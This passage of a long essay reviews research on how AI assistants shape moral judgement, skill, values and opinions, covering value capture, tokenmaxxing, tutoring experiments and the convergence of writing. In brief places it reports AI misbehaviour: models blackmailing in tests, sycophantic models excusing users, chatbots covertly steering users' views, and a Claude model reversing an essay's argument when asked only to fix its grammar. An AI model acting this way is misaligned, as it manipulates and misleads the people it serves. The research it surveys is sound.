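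Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. This is supported by the rise in misbehaviour, to 19 per cent, when they left out the final step of preparing the chats, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution. But the chats also differed from the test-like cases in other ways, such as having the user, rather than the AI, face the dilemma. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

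This study supports the worry about scores, because a developer who looked only at the original tests would have overestimated the improvement. It also shows that training can improve a model's conduct in cases it wasn't trained on, so optimisation needn't make moral behaviour worse. But refusing to blackmail people is a low standard, and the audits didn't test subtler judgement, such as whether a model would notice that an employee's work slipped after his caseload doubled.

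### Moral skill and practice

Even good advice could leave people who take it with less practice in moral judgement. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed this idea in 2015 as *moral deskilling*. Brian Patrick Green, who works on technology ethics at Santa Clara University, defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. He argues that people who delegate such decisions to AI will become worse at making them unless they make an effort to maintain the skill.

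A manager who decides hard cases herself learns which details she missed, sometimes by having to face the person she misjudged. She may never learn this if she signs the assistant's draft. Vallor also allows for moral upskilling, in which technology helps people develop their judgement. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that practising a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident when they have it with a person.

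In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) accepts that technology can cause ethical deskilling but disagrees with Vallor about how. He thinks technology is more likely to change what institutions can do than to stop individuals from developing the right traits. For example, a firm that adopts AI assessments might cancel the meetings in which managers used to question one another's decisions. Each manager might judge as well as before, but nobody would catch her mistakes. If Hovd is right, giving managers more practice wouldn't be enough, and the firm would also need to keep the meetings.

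The available experiments show that AI can influence moral opinions, which is different from weakening moral skill. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that the advice affected users' moral judgements even though it was inconsistent. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values (2026)*, 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to change the participants' views. Their judgements became stricter or more lenient, as intended, and the effect was larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot didn't change their judgements. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing and didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

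A friend or a good book can also change someone's mind for weeks, sometimes for the better. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to follow managers who did and didn't use an assistant, then give both groups new cases to judge alone. The results would suggest deskilling only if the managers who had used the assistant missed more of the important facts, not if they just reached different verdicts.

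### An expert or a questioner?

The best evidence for AI moral advice is that people rate it highly. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's without knowing who wrote them. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, though, and a reply to the study, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to writing style.

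Later studies used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with GPT-4o's. The Decoder reports that 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, but not significantly more nuanced.

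Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also recruited people with relevant training, including clergy and academics who work on ethics. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style. Raters who didn't know the source found GPT-4's advice and the column's about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The experts picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

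In a second experiment, 73 per cent of choices favoured a human adviser before people saw any advice. The share fell to 53 per cent after they read both replies with their sources labelled, and to 46 per cent without the labels. Some of the initial distrust evidently came from not having seen what the model could write.

These ratings make it hard to claim that AI moral advice is obviously shallow, and because the advice in Meincke and colleagues' study shared a style, fluent writing probably doesn't fully explain them. But the raters knew only what was in each letter, so they couldn't tell whether the advice overlooked something the writer had left out. They were also judging advice to a stranger, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' live chats judged advice about their own behaviour and gave higher ratings to the version that excused it. An impartial reader's high rating is therefore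 better evidence of good advice than the user's, although companies can collect users' ratings far more easily.

Ratings of single replies also can't show whether everyone gets the same advice. Appiah also gives many readers the same view, but they know it is one philosopher's opinion and rarely consult him about their own decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described even flattering models as "objective" or "fair", and that advice had more effect on people who thought its source was objective.

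Some researchers would prefer an assistant that helps people reason to one that gives verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals for a Socratic adviser, which would question users' assumptions and encourage them to reach their own conclusions. Such an adviser might ask the manager when the employee's work began to slip, what else changed that month, and how she would explain her decision to him. She would still make the judgement, and managers who answered differently could reach different decisions. This approach also avoids relying on artificial moral expertise, which *Limitations of Computational Morality* treats as unproven. That article cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that using AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence is easier than becoming truly cognitively enhanced by it.

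Questions don't always make the manager reflect, because a sycophantic assistant could ask only those that lead her to the answer she wants. Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as agreement, so gentle questions might reassure her when they should make her think again. If she is in a hurry, she may rate an assistant that asks questions lower than one that just writes the assessment. A developer would therefore need evidence other than her rating to tell whether the questions help, such as whether she asks about the caseload next time without being reminded.

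## When people take the measure as their goal, and lose practice

Like AI developers, students and scientists pursue scores, such as grades and citation counts. They may start by treating the number as a rough sign of something better and end up wanting the number itself. An AI assistant that helps them raise it may also leave them with less practice at the work it is meant to measure.

### From rich values to a simple measure

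The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends. The friends wore Fitbits, and they turned down the opera and cancelled dinners because they hadn't walked enough steps that day. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He calls this value capture, and says it happens when:

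1. A person has rich or subtle values, or is still working out what she values.
2. She is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
3. She adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

His main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of a magazine's ranking of American law schools. Before the ranking existed, applicants read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby, so applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal career. Once the ranking appeared, most applicants in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder studied wanted to get into the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one. Some had a practical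 reason, because employers look at rankings too, but most seemed to care about rank for its own sake.

Most of the schools also abandoned their distinctive missions. Nguyen can explain this without value capture, because a school that fell in the ranking lost donations and applicants. Its administrators had to respond regardless of their own values.

A captured person may still describe her values as she always did. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, an academic sincerely says she cares about truth and understanding, but she judges each article by its citations and then writes more like the successful ones. Similarly, a student might say she wants to understand how money affects happiness, yet judge every draft by the grade she expects.

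### Why people adopt the number

Numbers are attractive partly because they are easy to think with. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a claim if it is familiar or printed in a legible font, and Nguyen suggests that numbers benefit in the same way. Clear goals are also pleasant, as they are in games. A student who wants a high average can look it up, without having to keep asking whether she is getting a good education.

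Numbers also make decisions easier to justify to other people. A manager may struggle to explain to head office why an employee's help for a newcomer mattered, but anyone there can understand that the employee filed forty reports. Nguyen draws here on the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that numbers are easy to understand elsewhere because people have removed the context. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, but can't tell from the acreage alone whether the land will support a family.

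Even people who choose their own targets face this pressure. In a slightly fictionalised example, Nguyen and other humanities staff at his university agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for more creative work from new staff. But the group had no measure of creativity that successive representatives could track for years, so creativity couldn't easily become a target.

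Nguyen objects that a captured person hands over the job of working out what matters to her. He borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people improve their goals by living with them. They try one, notice whether it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs, tried to do them gracefully, and began to enjoy himself. A climber who had adopted the scale as her own value would have had no reason to change.

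Nguyen argues that people know their own circumstances better than a large institution can, so the goals they adjust for themselves tend to suit them better. He doesn't assume that values must come from within or that institutions mean harm. He accepts that a precise shared target is sometimes worth the poor fit, as it may be for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates.

AI assistants fit this account only in some uses. Users can't adopt the reward model's score as a goal because they never see it. But if the student asks an assistant to mark her essay out of ten, and keeps rewriting until the mark goes up, she has adopted a simplified measure of good writing that she can't inspect or adjust. Institutions can also build their own measures into AI. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of algorithms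 that predict student success and optimise for graduation rates, which don't capture growth in curiosity or creativity. A tutor who relies on such a system may start to judge students by the same narrow standard.

### Goodhart's law and surrogation

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law in that it concerns the person rather than the measure. A Fitbit can count steps correctly, and steps can remain a good sign of fitness, even as its owner gives up the opera to raise the count. Conversely, the contractors in Texarkana made test scores useless by teaching pupils the answers, but they did not necessarily value the scores for their own sake.

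A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Value capture*, notes that someone who pursues a bad proxy gets less of what she wants, but a captured person wants the proxy and may be getting plenty of it. By her own present standards, nothing has gone wrong. Nguyen has to answer that the captured person's new goal suits her life less well than the one she would have developed, which is harder to show than a wrong score.

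Management researchers call a similar effect "surrogation". A manager whose job is to make customers happier may begin to treat the score on a satisfaction survey as if it were their happiness. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in translation*, found in two experiments that managers tend to use measures in place of the strategy behind them, but do so less when their pay depends on several measures of the same goal. *Surrogation*, a later study of measurement and mental effort, found that the presence of a measure was enough to produce the effect, even with no pay attached. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* found that managers who had helped to select the strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures.

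Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure stands for, so evidence can correct it. If the manager learns that unhappy customers have been giving high scores out of politeness, she should lose interest in the score, whereas someone who values the score itself would keep pursuing it. Application capture falls between the two, because the academic who counts citations still believes she is pursuing understanding. The experiments on surrogation are therefore good evidence that measures can displace goals in people's decisions, but they don't show that people's deeper values have changed.

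### Ranking staff by AI use

In early 2026 some technology companies began to treat heavy use of AI, measured in tokens, as a sign of a good employee. People called the pursuit of high totals *tokenmaxxing*. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics". Munis (2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in May that Amazon staff were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard.

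The count was presumably accurate, but it failed as a guide to useful work because a wasted token counts as much as a useful one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but it isn't good evidence of value capture. An employee who runs an agent on pointless tasks knows that she isn't doing anything valuable. She wants a safe position in the ranking, or perhaps just the title.

Some executives came closer to surrogation. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, as saying that something is wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year isn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. But Nvidia profits when companies use more AI, so his remark may reflect its interests rather than confusion about productivity. The best hint of capture in the report comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who admitted that tokenmaxxing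 can be addictive. It would be stronger evidence if developers solved a hard problem with pen and paper and felt they had wasted the day.

The practice also had a reasonable purpose. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, from a research programme on software teams, recommends that companies move on from it, but says a leaderboard can encourage hesitant developers to try new tools at little risk. The worst behaviour wasn't typical. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) talked to more than 50 business customers and concluded that reports about companies such as Meta and Uber were overstated. They blamed the behaviour on poor incentives that they didn't find at other organisations.

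By June, some companies had changed course. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping how much AI their staff could use. But in *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an executive at another company said its spending on tokens had risen from $20,000 in December to an estimated $1 million in July, and that it didn't want people to stop.

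The reversal shows that an organisation can drop a bad measure within months. But a large bill was a major reason for the change, and many companies replaced one number with another. Huang and colleagues report that employees with a token budget now game a separate Microsoft subscription to make their allowance last. Scott Wu, who runs the AI coding company Cognition, suggested in Fortune (2026) that employers rank people by their output instead. That would be an improvement, but employers would then have to measure output, and lines of code are as easy to pad as tokens.

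### Choosing a measure and giving it up

If companies can drop a measure, perhaps individuals can too. *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an unsigned essay, argues that the owner of a Fitbit thought about her goal when she bought it and decided then to pursue steps, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. It suggests that this is harmless if she adopted the measure willingly and occasionally checks that her reasons still hold.

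Nguyen agrees about this case, which he calls the controlled use of a proxy rather than value capture. After a few months the wearer asks whether she feels healthier, and changes the goal if she doesn't. The disagreement is therefore about how often people make that check. Nguyen says many people have told him they put on a Fitbit to get healthier and realised years later that they had forgotten about health. These are anecdotes, and people who kept their measures under control would have had less reason to tell him. In *Objectivity Laundering*, he adds that metrics look so scientific that people may not realise they have a choice.

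He also denies that consent removes the harm. He compares adopting a metric to accepting a software licence, where the user can accept or refuse the whole but can't change a clause. He is right that a person may freely choose a goal that fits her badly, but this makes the case against value capture depend on the particular measure, much as Neth's account of when proxies do harm depends on which goods they sacrifice.

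*The Value of Value Capture* goes further and argues that capture can be good because it stops people deliberating. A recovering alcoholic who weighs up each drink may find a decent reason for every one, and a year of such decisions could ruin her health. If she cares only about an unbroken run of sober days, she won't reconsider whether to drink each evening. The same reasoning applies wherever a person does better by following a policy blindly than by judging each case.

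Nguyen can accept this, since he says value capture involves a trade-off and isn't always wrong. But it is a poor model for moral judgement. A manager who resolved never to reconsider her rule about missed deadlines would resist weak excuses, but she would also overlook the employee whose caseload had doubled.

Giving up a measure also takes power that many people lack. In *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his 2026 book, Nguyen points out that a player who dislikes a game can stop, while an employee who ignores her targets may lose her job. He recommends keeping some ironic distance from measures, so that a broadcaster, for example, pursues subscribers to reach people but is willing to lose some to make a better programme. His own experience suggests that this is possible but difficult. He spent ten years chasing publication in highly ranked journals, and nearly left philosophy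 before he dropped the rankings and followed his curiosity. After five years of work on the subject, he still catches himself wanting to cut his child's screen time, although an hour of it could be spent on either a documentary or a mindless clicking game.

Nguyen now has the students in one of his classes design their own grading system. He values the resulting arguments about what education is for more than the system itself. The experiments on surrogation give some independent reason to think the exercise could help, since managers who had chosen a strategy were better at keeping it in mind.

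### Better work without more ability

People can keep their own goals and still gradually lose, or never develop, the ability to pursue them alone. Moral deskilling is one version of this worry. Researchers can test for it more directly than for value capture, by taking the assistant away and seeing how well people do without it.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a standard chat interface to GPT-4. A third set of classes had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers had given this tutor the correct solutions and notes on common mistakes, and instructed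 it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The table compares the two AI groups with the students who had no AI.

| Assistant | Score in practice, with AI | Score in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% higher | no significant difference |

Students with the standard chatbot often asked it for the answer. They did better in practice but worse in the exam, when they no longer had it, yet they didn't think they had learned any less. The tutor avoided this harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, but did no better in the exam than students who had worked alone. In both groups, the practice score was a very poor guide to what students could do by themselves.

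The experiment doesn't show exactly what made the difference. GPT-4 answered these problems correctly only about half the time, so the standard chatbot may have done some of the harm by teaching mistakes. The tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints, and either could have helped. But both assistants used the same model, so a developer or a school can prevent this kind of harm without changing how the model was trained, which counts against blaming the harm on optimisation alone.

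Hints aren't always safer than answers. In Kumar and colleagues' word-puzzle experiment, hints, rather than answers, left people doing worse when they worked alone. The two studies differ in too many ways for either to refute the other, but together they cast doubt on any simple rule about hints and answers.

The Turkish students learned less than they would have without the chatbot, which isn't the same as losing a skill they already had. As evidence of loss, Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists became more productive early on while their expertise gradually eroded. They point out that people need expertise to write good requests and to check what an assistant produces. A professional who relies on AI may therefore become less able to notice when it is wrong, and always having the assistant available doesn't fully resolve this concern.

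*Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) found no such decline. Thirty young adults spent four weeks on problem-solving and verbal tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. Those with ChatGPT finished several tasks faster and more accurately, but standardised tests before and after showed no significant change in anyone's problem-solving or verbal comprehension. The study fits the general pattern that people do better work with assistance but don't get better at working without it, and it gives no sign that a month of use makes people worse at thinking.

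But it couldn't have detected a modest effect. With thirty people split into two equal groups, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which would be enormous for a month's use of a chatbot. Broad mental abilities are also unlikely to change as quickly as a particular skill, so the student could do as well as ever on a verbal test and still be out of practice at building an argument.

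Sound evidence on how AI affects learning is scarce. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. How people use an assistant therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether they use one.

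### Training for later outcomes

A student may well give a high rating to an assistant that does her homework. Denton and colleagues call training that relies on such ratings *alignment myopia*, because the ratings reflect how satisfied people are now and largely leave out how repeated use affects them. In November 2026 they proposed "long-horizon alignment", which would also train assistants on evidence about people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over days, months and years. They want developers to keep caring about immediate usefulness, but also to find out where it conflicts with later well-being and balance the two.

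A simple version of the idea would reward an answer according to

immediate rating + w × later score without help

where w is the weight the developer gives to the later result. Suppose the student would rate a full solution 9 out of 10 and a hint 7. A month later, working alone, she would score 5 after getting solutions and 6 after getting hints. The solution earns 9 + 5w and the hint earns 7 + 6w, so training favours the hint only if w is greater than 2. These numbers are invented, and in practice the later scores would be very hard to obtain.

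One difficulty is that an assistant's effect on someone's skill may take a year to appear. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and surveys that follow the same people over time are hard to run on a large scale, and usually produce results after developers have built the model. By then, users may have moved on to a newer one.

A developer in a hurry might settle for measuring retention, as the companies behind recommender systems often did. Retention would be a particularly bad measure for an assistant, because a student who can no longer write without the assistant will come back more often than one who has learned to write alone, so rewarding retention could end up rewarding dependence.

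It is also hard to attribute a later outcome to the assistant. If the student's writing gets worse, the cause might be the assistant, a new teacher or trouble at home. A developer could deal with much of this by giving users different versions of the assistant at random. But to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, the developer would need nearly 1,600 people for each version to stay in the study. Even then, the developer would know only which version was better overall, not which of the thousands of answers each person received had made the difference.

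The hardest question is who decides what is good for the user. A manager with a dozen assessments to finish may not want a writing lesson, and she may be right, since people often give up old skills without regret. Denton and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism and note that ideas of well-being vary between people and cultures. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by whose values.

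Developers could leave some of this to users. The student might tell her assistant in September to give her only hints, but the night before a December deadline, she may ask for the whole essay. The developer would then have to decide which request to respect, and she would rate the assistant higher that night if it wrote the essay.

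## Agreement, similarity and intellectual conformity

If a student lets an AI assistant write her essay, it may look much like her classmates' essays even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. She may also adopt the assistant's opinion and defend it in words nobody else would use. Anyone who compares the essays will notice the similar writing but miss the adopted opinion, which has more to do with how she thinks.

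*Conformity* means adopting a view or approach because it comes from other people or a shared tool, rather than for one's own reasons. People easily confuse it with similar wording and with agreement based on shared evidence.

### A theorem, a phrase and an opinion

Nearly everyone who has studied the question accepts that there is no largest prime number. Euclid proved it by showing that if you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. People who have followed the proof all agree, but none of them is conforming, because each accepts the theorem on the strength of reasoning she understands. Most people, though, accept it because a teacher told them it was true. That can also be a good reason, because mathematicians check one another's proofs and would be delighted to find a mistake in a famous one. Trusting a source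 isn't conformity if the person has good reason to think it reliable on that question.

People can adopt the same fashionable words without coming to share the same views. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found a sharp rise after 2022 in words such as "delve" and "intricate" in scientific writing. A biologist who starts to "delve into" her results has picked up a word, perhaps from a chatbot, but she may still think the same things about her cells. Several of these words also became rarer in 2024, once people knew them as signs of AI writing, whereas views are usually harder to drop.

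Suppose a student asks an AI assistant whether money leads to happiness, reads that it does up to a point, and argues for that view in her own words. Suppose also that she would have argued the opposite if the assistant had given the opposite answer. She is conforming to the assistant, even if nobody else in her class shares her view.

These cases suggest asking what the person would think if the source had given a different view with the same confidence. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing what an assistant suggests. The test is imperfect because someone may change her mind after reading a good argument, and then she has a reason of her own. But this can't be tested in studies that only measure how similar people's work is, and most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from such studies.

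### Style

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts, mostly Reddit stories, local news articles from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer-science papers. For each month, they calculated how much the complexity of the writing varied between texts. This variation declined in all three types of text after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

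The decline alone can't show that AI caused it. Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, though it then fell almost three times as fast. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written texts helped predict later changes in variation. It did for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles. Even for the stories and abstracts, some third trend could have driven both AI use and the change in variation. The test for the stories also had little data, because it used the previous 20 months of a series only 83 months long.

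Their best-known figure, a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance of writing complexity, comes from a controlled test, not from these trends. They had three language models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. Comparing each text with its original isolates the models' effect. However, abstracts became somewhat more varied when one model, Llama 3, corrected their grammar. Real writers can also reject a model's changes, which the test didn't allow.

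By the researchers' measure, the polished texts kept their core content, with 87 per cent scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. But a text can score highly even when its argument has changed. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the disadvantages. A Claude model that was supposed to correct only the grammar kept most of the words but wrote that the disadvantages didn't outweigh the advantages.

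Polishing also removes clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess authors' traits from their writing, then tested them on polished versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. For age, the programs' score dropped from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. This loss matters to psychologists who study people through their language and to writers who want to sound like themselves. It isn't evidence of intellectual conformity, because a writer can accept smoother sentences without adopting anyone else's view.

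Kosch and colleagues found no general narrowing in the full text of 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary grew more varied, and the shift in word choice began before authors could have used language models. Many of their measures concern variety within papers, so they don't directly contradict a decline in variation between texts. Their one direct measure of convergence, how many phrases different papers share, did rise, but the rise began in 2021 and the measure was back at its historical level by 2026.

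### Methods

Computer code makes it easier to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studies 61,565 programs that people submitted to machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

One result tracks a choice that is almost purely a matter of fashion. Programmers often set a "seed", a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Nearly any number will do, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Its share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and after ChatGPT's release that monthly growth rose by another 0.9 points. By May 2026, 91.9 per cent of the programs that set a seed used 42 at least once.

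Burtch then compared programs within each contest in two ways. The first counted short sequences of code, which reflects names and habits of expression. The second used embeddings from a model trained to find code that does a similar job. To check the measures, Burtch wrote artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and each measure detected the difference it was meant to detect. After ChatGPT's release, the contestants' code became more alike on the first measure, with no significant change on the second.

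Everyone in a given contest works on the same problem, so a change in the problems can't explain the result. The pattern also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it either.

It is less certain that methods did not converge than that expression did. The average distance between programs' methods could have fallen as much as the distance between their expression, because a decline that large is within the margin of error. A calculation of how many independent ways the programs in a contest differ gives firmer evidence that methods did not converge, since this number fell for expression and if anything rose for methods. But in contests with more AI-written code, methods were somewhat more similar, by about half as much as expression was.

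Burtch's explanation is that people's work converges in the parts they leave to the assistant. Contestants choose an algorithm themselves and let the assistant name the variables and load the data. Consistent with this, convergence was greatest in names, data loading and plotting, and absent in the calls to machine-learning algorithms. Contestants also have good reason to keep the important choices, because Kaggle rewards people who beat the rest. The manager has less reason to do so, and if she leaves both the judgement and the phrasing to the assistant, her assessments may converge with other managers' in both.

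### Arguments

When people leave the argument to a model, they have fewer arguments to choose from. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave models from five companies the questions from 195 New York Times debates, for which the newspaper had invited 1,039 short essays. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3 per cent were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically replied that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop neurotically pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while another wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred.

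The contrast partly reflects how the comparison was set up. Editors who invite several people to a debate presumably want them to disagree, so ordinary writers might have repeated one another more. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument, which removed any variety within a model. They used another language model to judge which arguments overlapped, though its broad judgements mostly matched those of two human annotators.

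Even among essays with the same main argument, 41 per cent of the supporting points in people's essays were unique, compared with only 9.1 per cent in the models' essays. Asking the models for diverse essays helped, but a typical model still produced only about half of the distinct main arguments people made. Together, the five models produced 98 per cent of the arguments made by several people and 68 per cent of those made by only one person. Evaluators designed to reflect human preferences also favoured the common arguments, so training on such preferences could make the problem worse.

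This evidence is about what models write, so it does not show similarity or conformity among people. Abdulhai and colleagues' trial comes closer because it examined participants' essays on money and happiness. Heavy use of the assistant was associated with a rise of nearly 70 per cent in the number of essays that took neither side. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models take strong positions less often than people do. But the trial randomised only access to the assistant. Participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

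Heavy users were also more likely to say that the essay wasn't creative and wasn't in their own voice. Writers who notice this may not believe what the essay says, so the neutral essays could be similar even if the writers' opinions were not. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the writers what they thought about money and happiness before and after writing.

An AI's judgement can affect decisions even if the person who submits it doesn't believe it. In the peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues examined, those written by language models put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on matters such as reproducibility and scalability. They also gave scores a full point higher on average. Reviewers who use AI to write their reviews may be more lenient or hurried anyway, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the whole difference. Still, the AI-written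 reviews may change which papers the conference accepts, whatever the reviewers themselves value in research.

### Research topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of convergence, covering 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify papers that applied AI methods. Scientists who wrote such papers had the higher output and citations mentioned earlier, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't. The researchers still found the gap in output and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully identify cause and effect.

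To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper into an embedding and calculated how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't measure a decline across science as a whole. The AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Papers that share any one tool, such as an electron microscope, might well cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. Most of the AI was also very different from a chat assistant. The most common methods included support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and neural networks for analysing images. The results for the period since ChatGPT agree with the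 earlier ones, but the researchers call them preliminary.

Hao and colleagues found that the availability of data was a major factor in the narrowing. AI methods need a lot of data, so scientists who use them move towards topics that have it and away from questions where it is scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena. If thousands of scientists each independently choose a topic because they can get data for it, the field narrows without anyone conforming.

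### Opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) comes close to the ideal test for opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is either good or bad.

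People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Both assistants moved opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Laziness can't explain all of this, because people wrote 63 per cent of the sentences entirely by themselves, and posts shifted even among those who spent four to six minutes writing.

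Because chance decided which assistant people had, the assistant must have caused the difference. Whether this was conformity depends on how it worked. Jakesch and colleagues distinguish three routes:

- Informational influence, in which the suggestions bring up facts or arguments the writer hadn't considered. If those persuade her, she has reasons of her own.
- Normative influence, in which she goes along with the assistant to meet its expectations, as people do with one another. This is conformity in the everyday sense.
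- Behavioural influence, in which the suggestions lead her to write something she wouldn't have written, and she then infers from her own words what she must think. This is also conformity, though she wouldn't recognise it.

They doubt that information explains the whole effect, because posts favoured the assistant's position from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually, and most people didn't notice its slant. Neither point is decisive, because the assistant could offer an argument as soon as someone paused, and people can be persuaded by a one-sided case without noticing the bias.

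Later experiments provide better evidence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, and attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did, which suggests that information alone doesn't explain the effect. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

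This is the strongest evidence of conformity in the field, but the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, and an ordinary assistant's accidental leanings are likely to be weaker. Conformity to assistants can also drive opinions apart, as it did in this experiment, where Jakesch and colleagues' two assistants pulled people in opposite directions. Opinions across a population would converge only if most people used assistants that leaned the same way.

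### Choices

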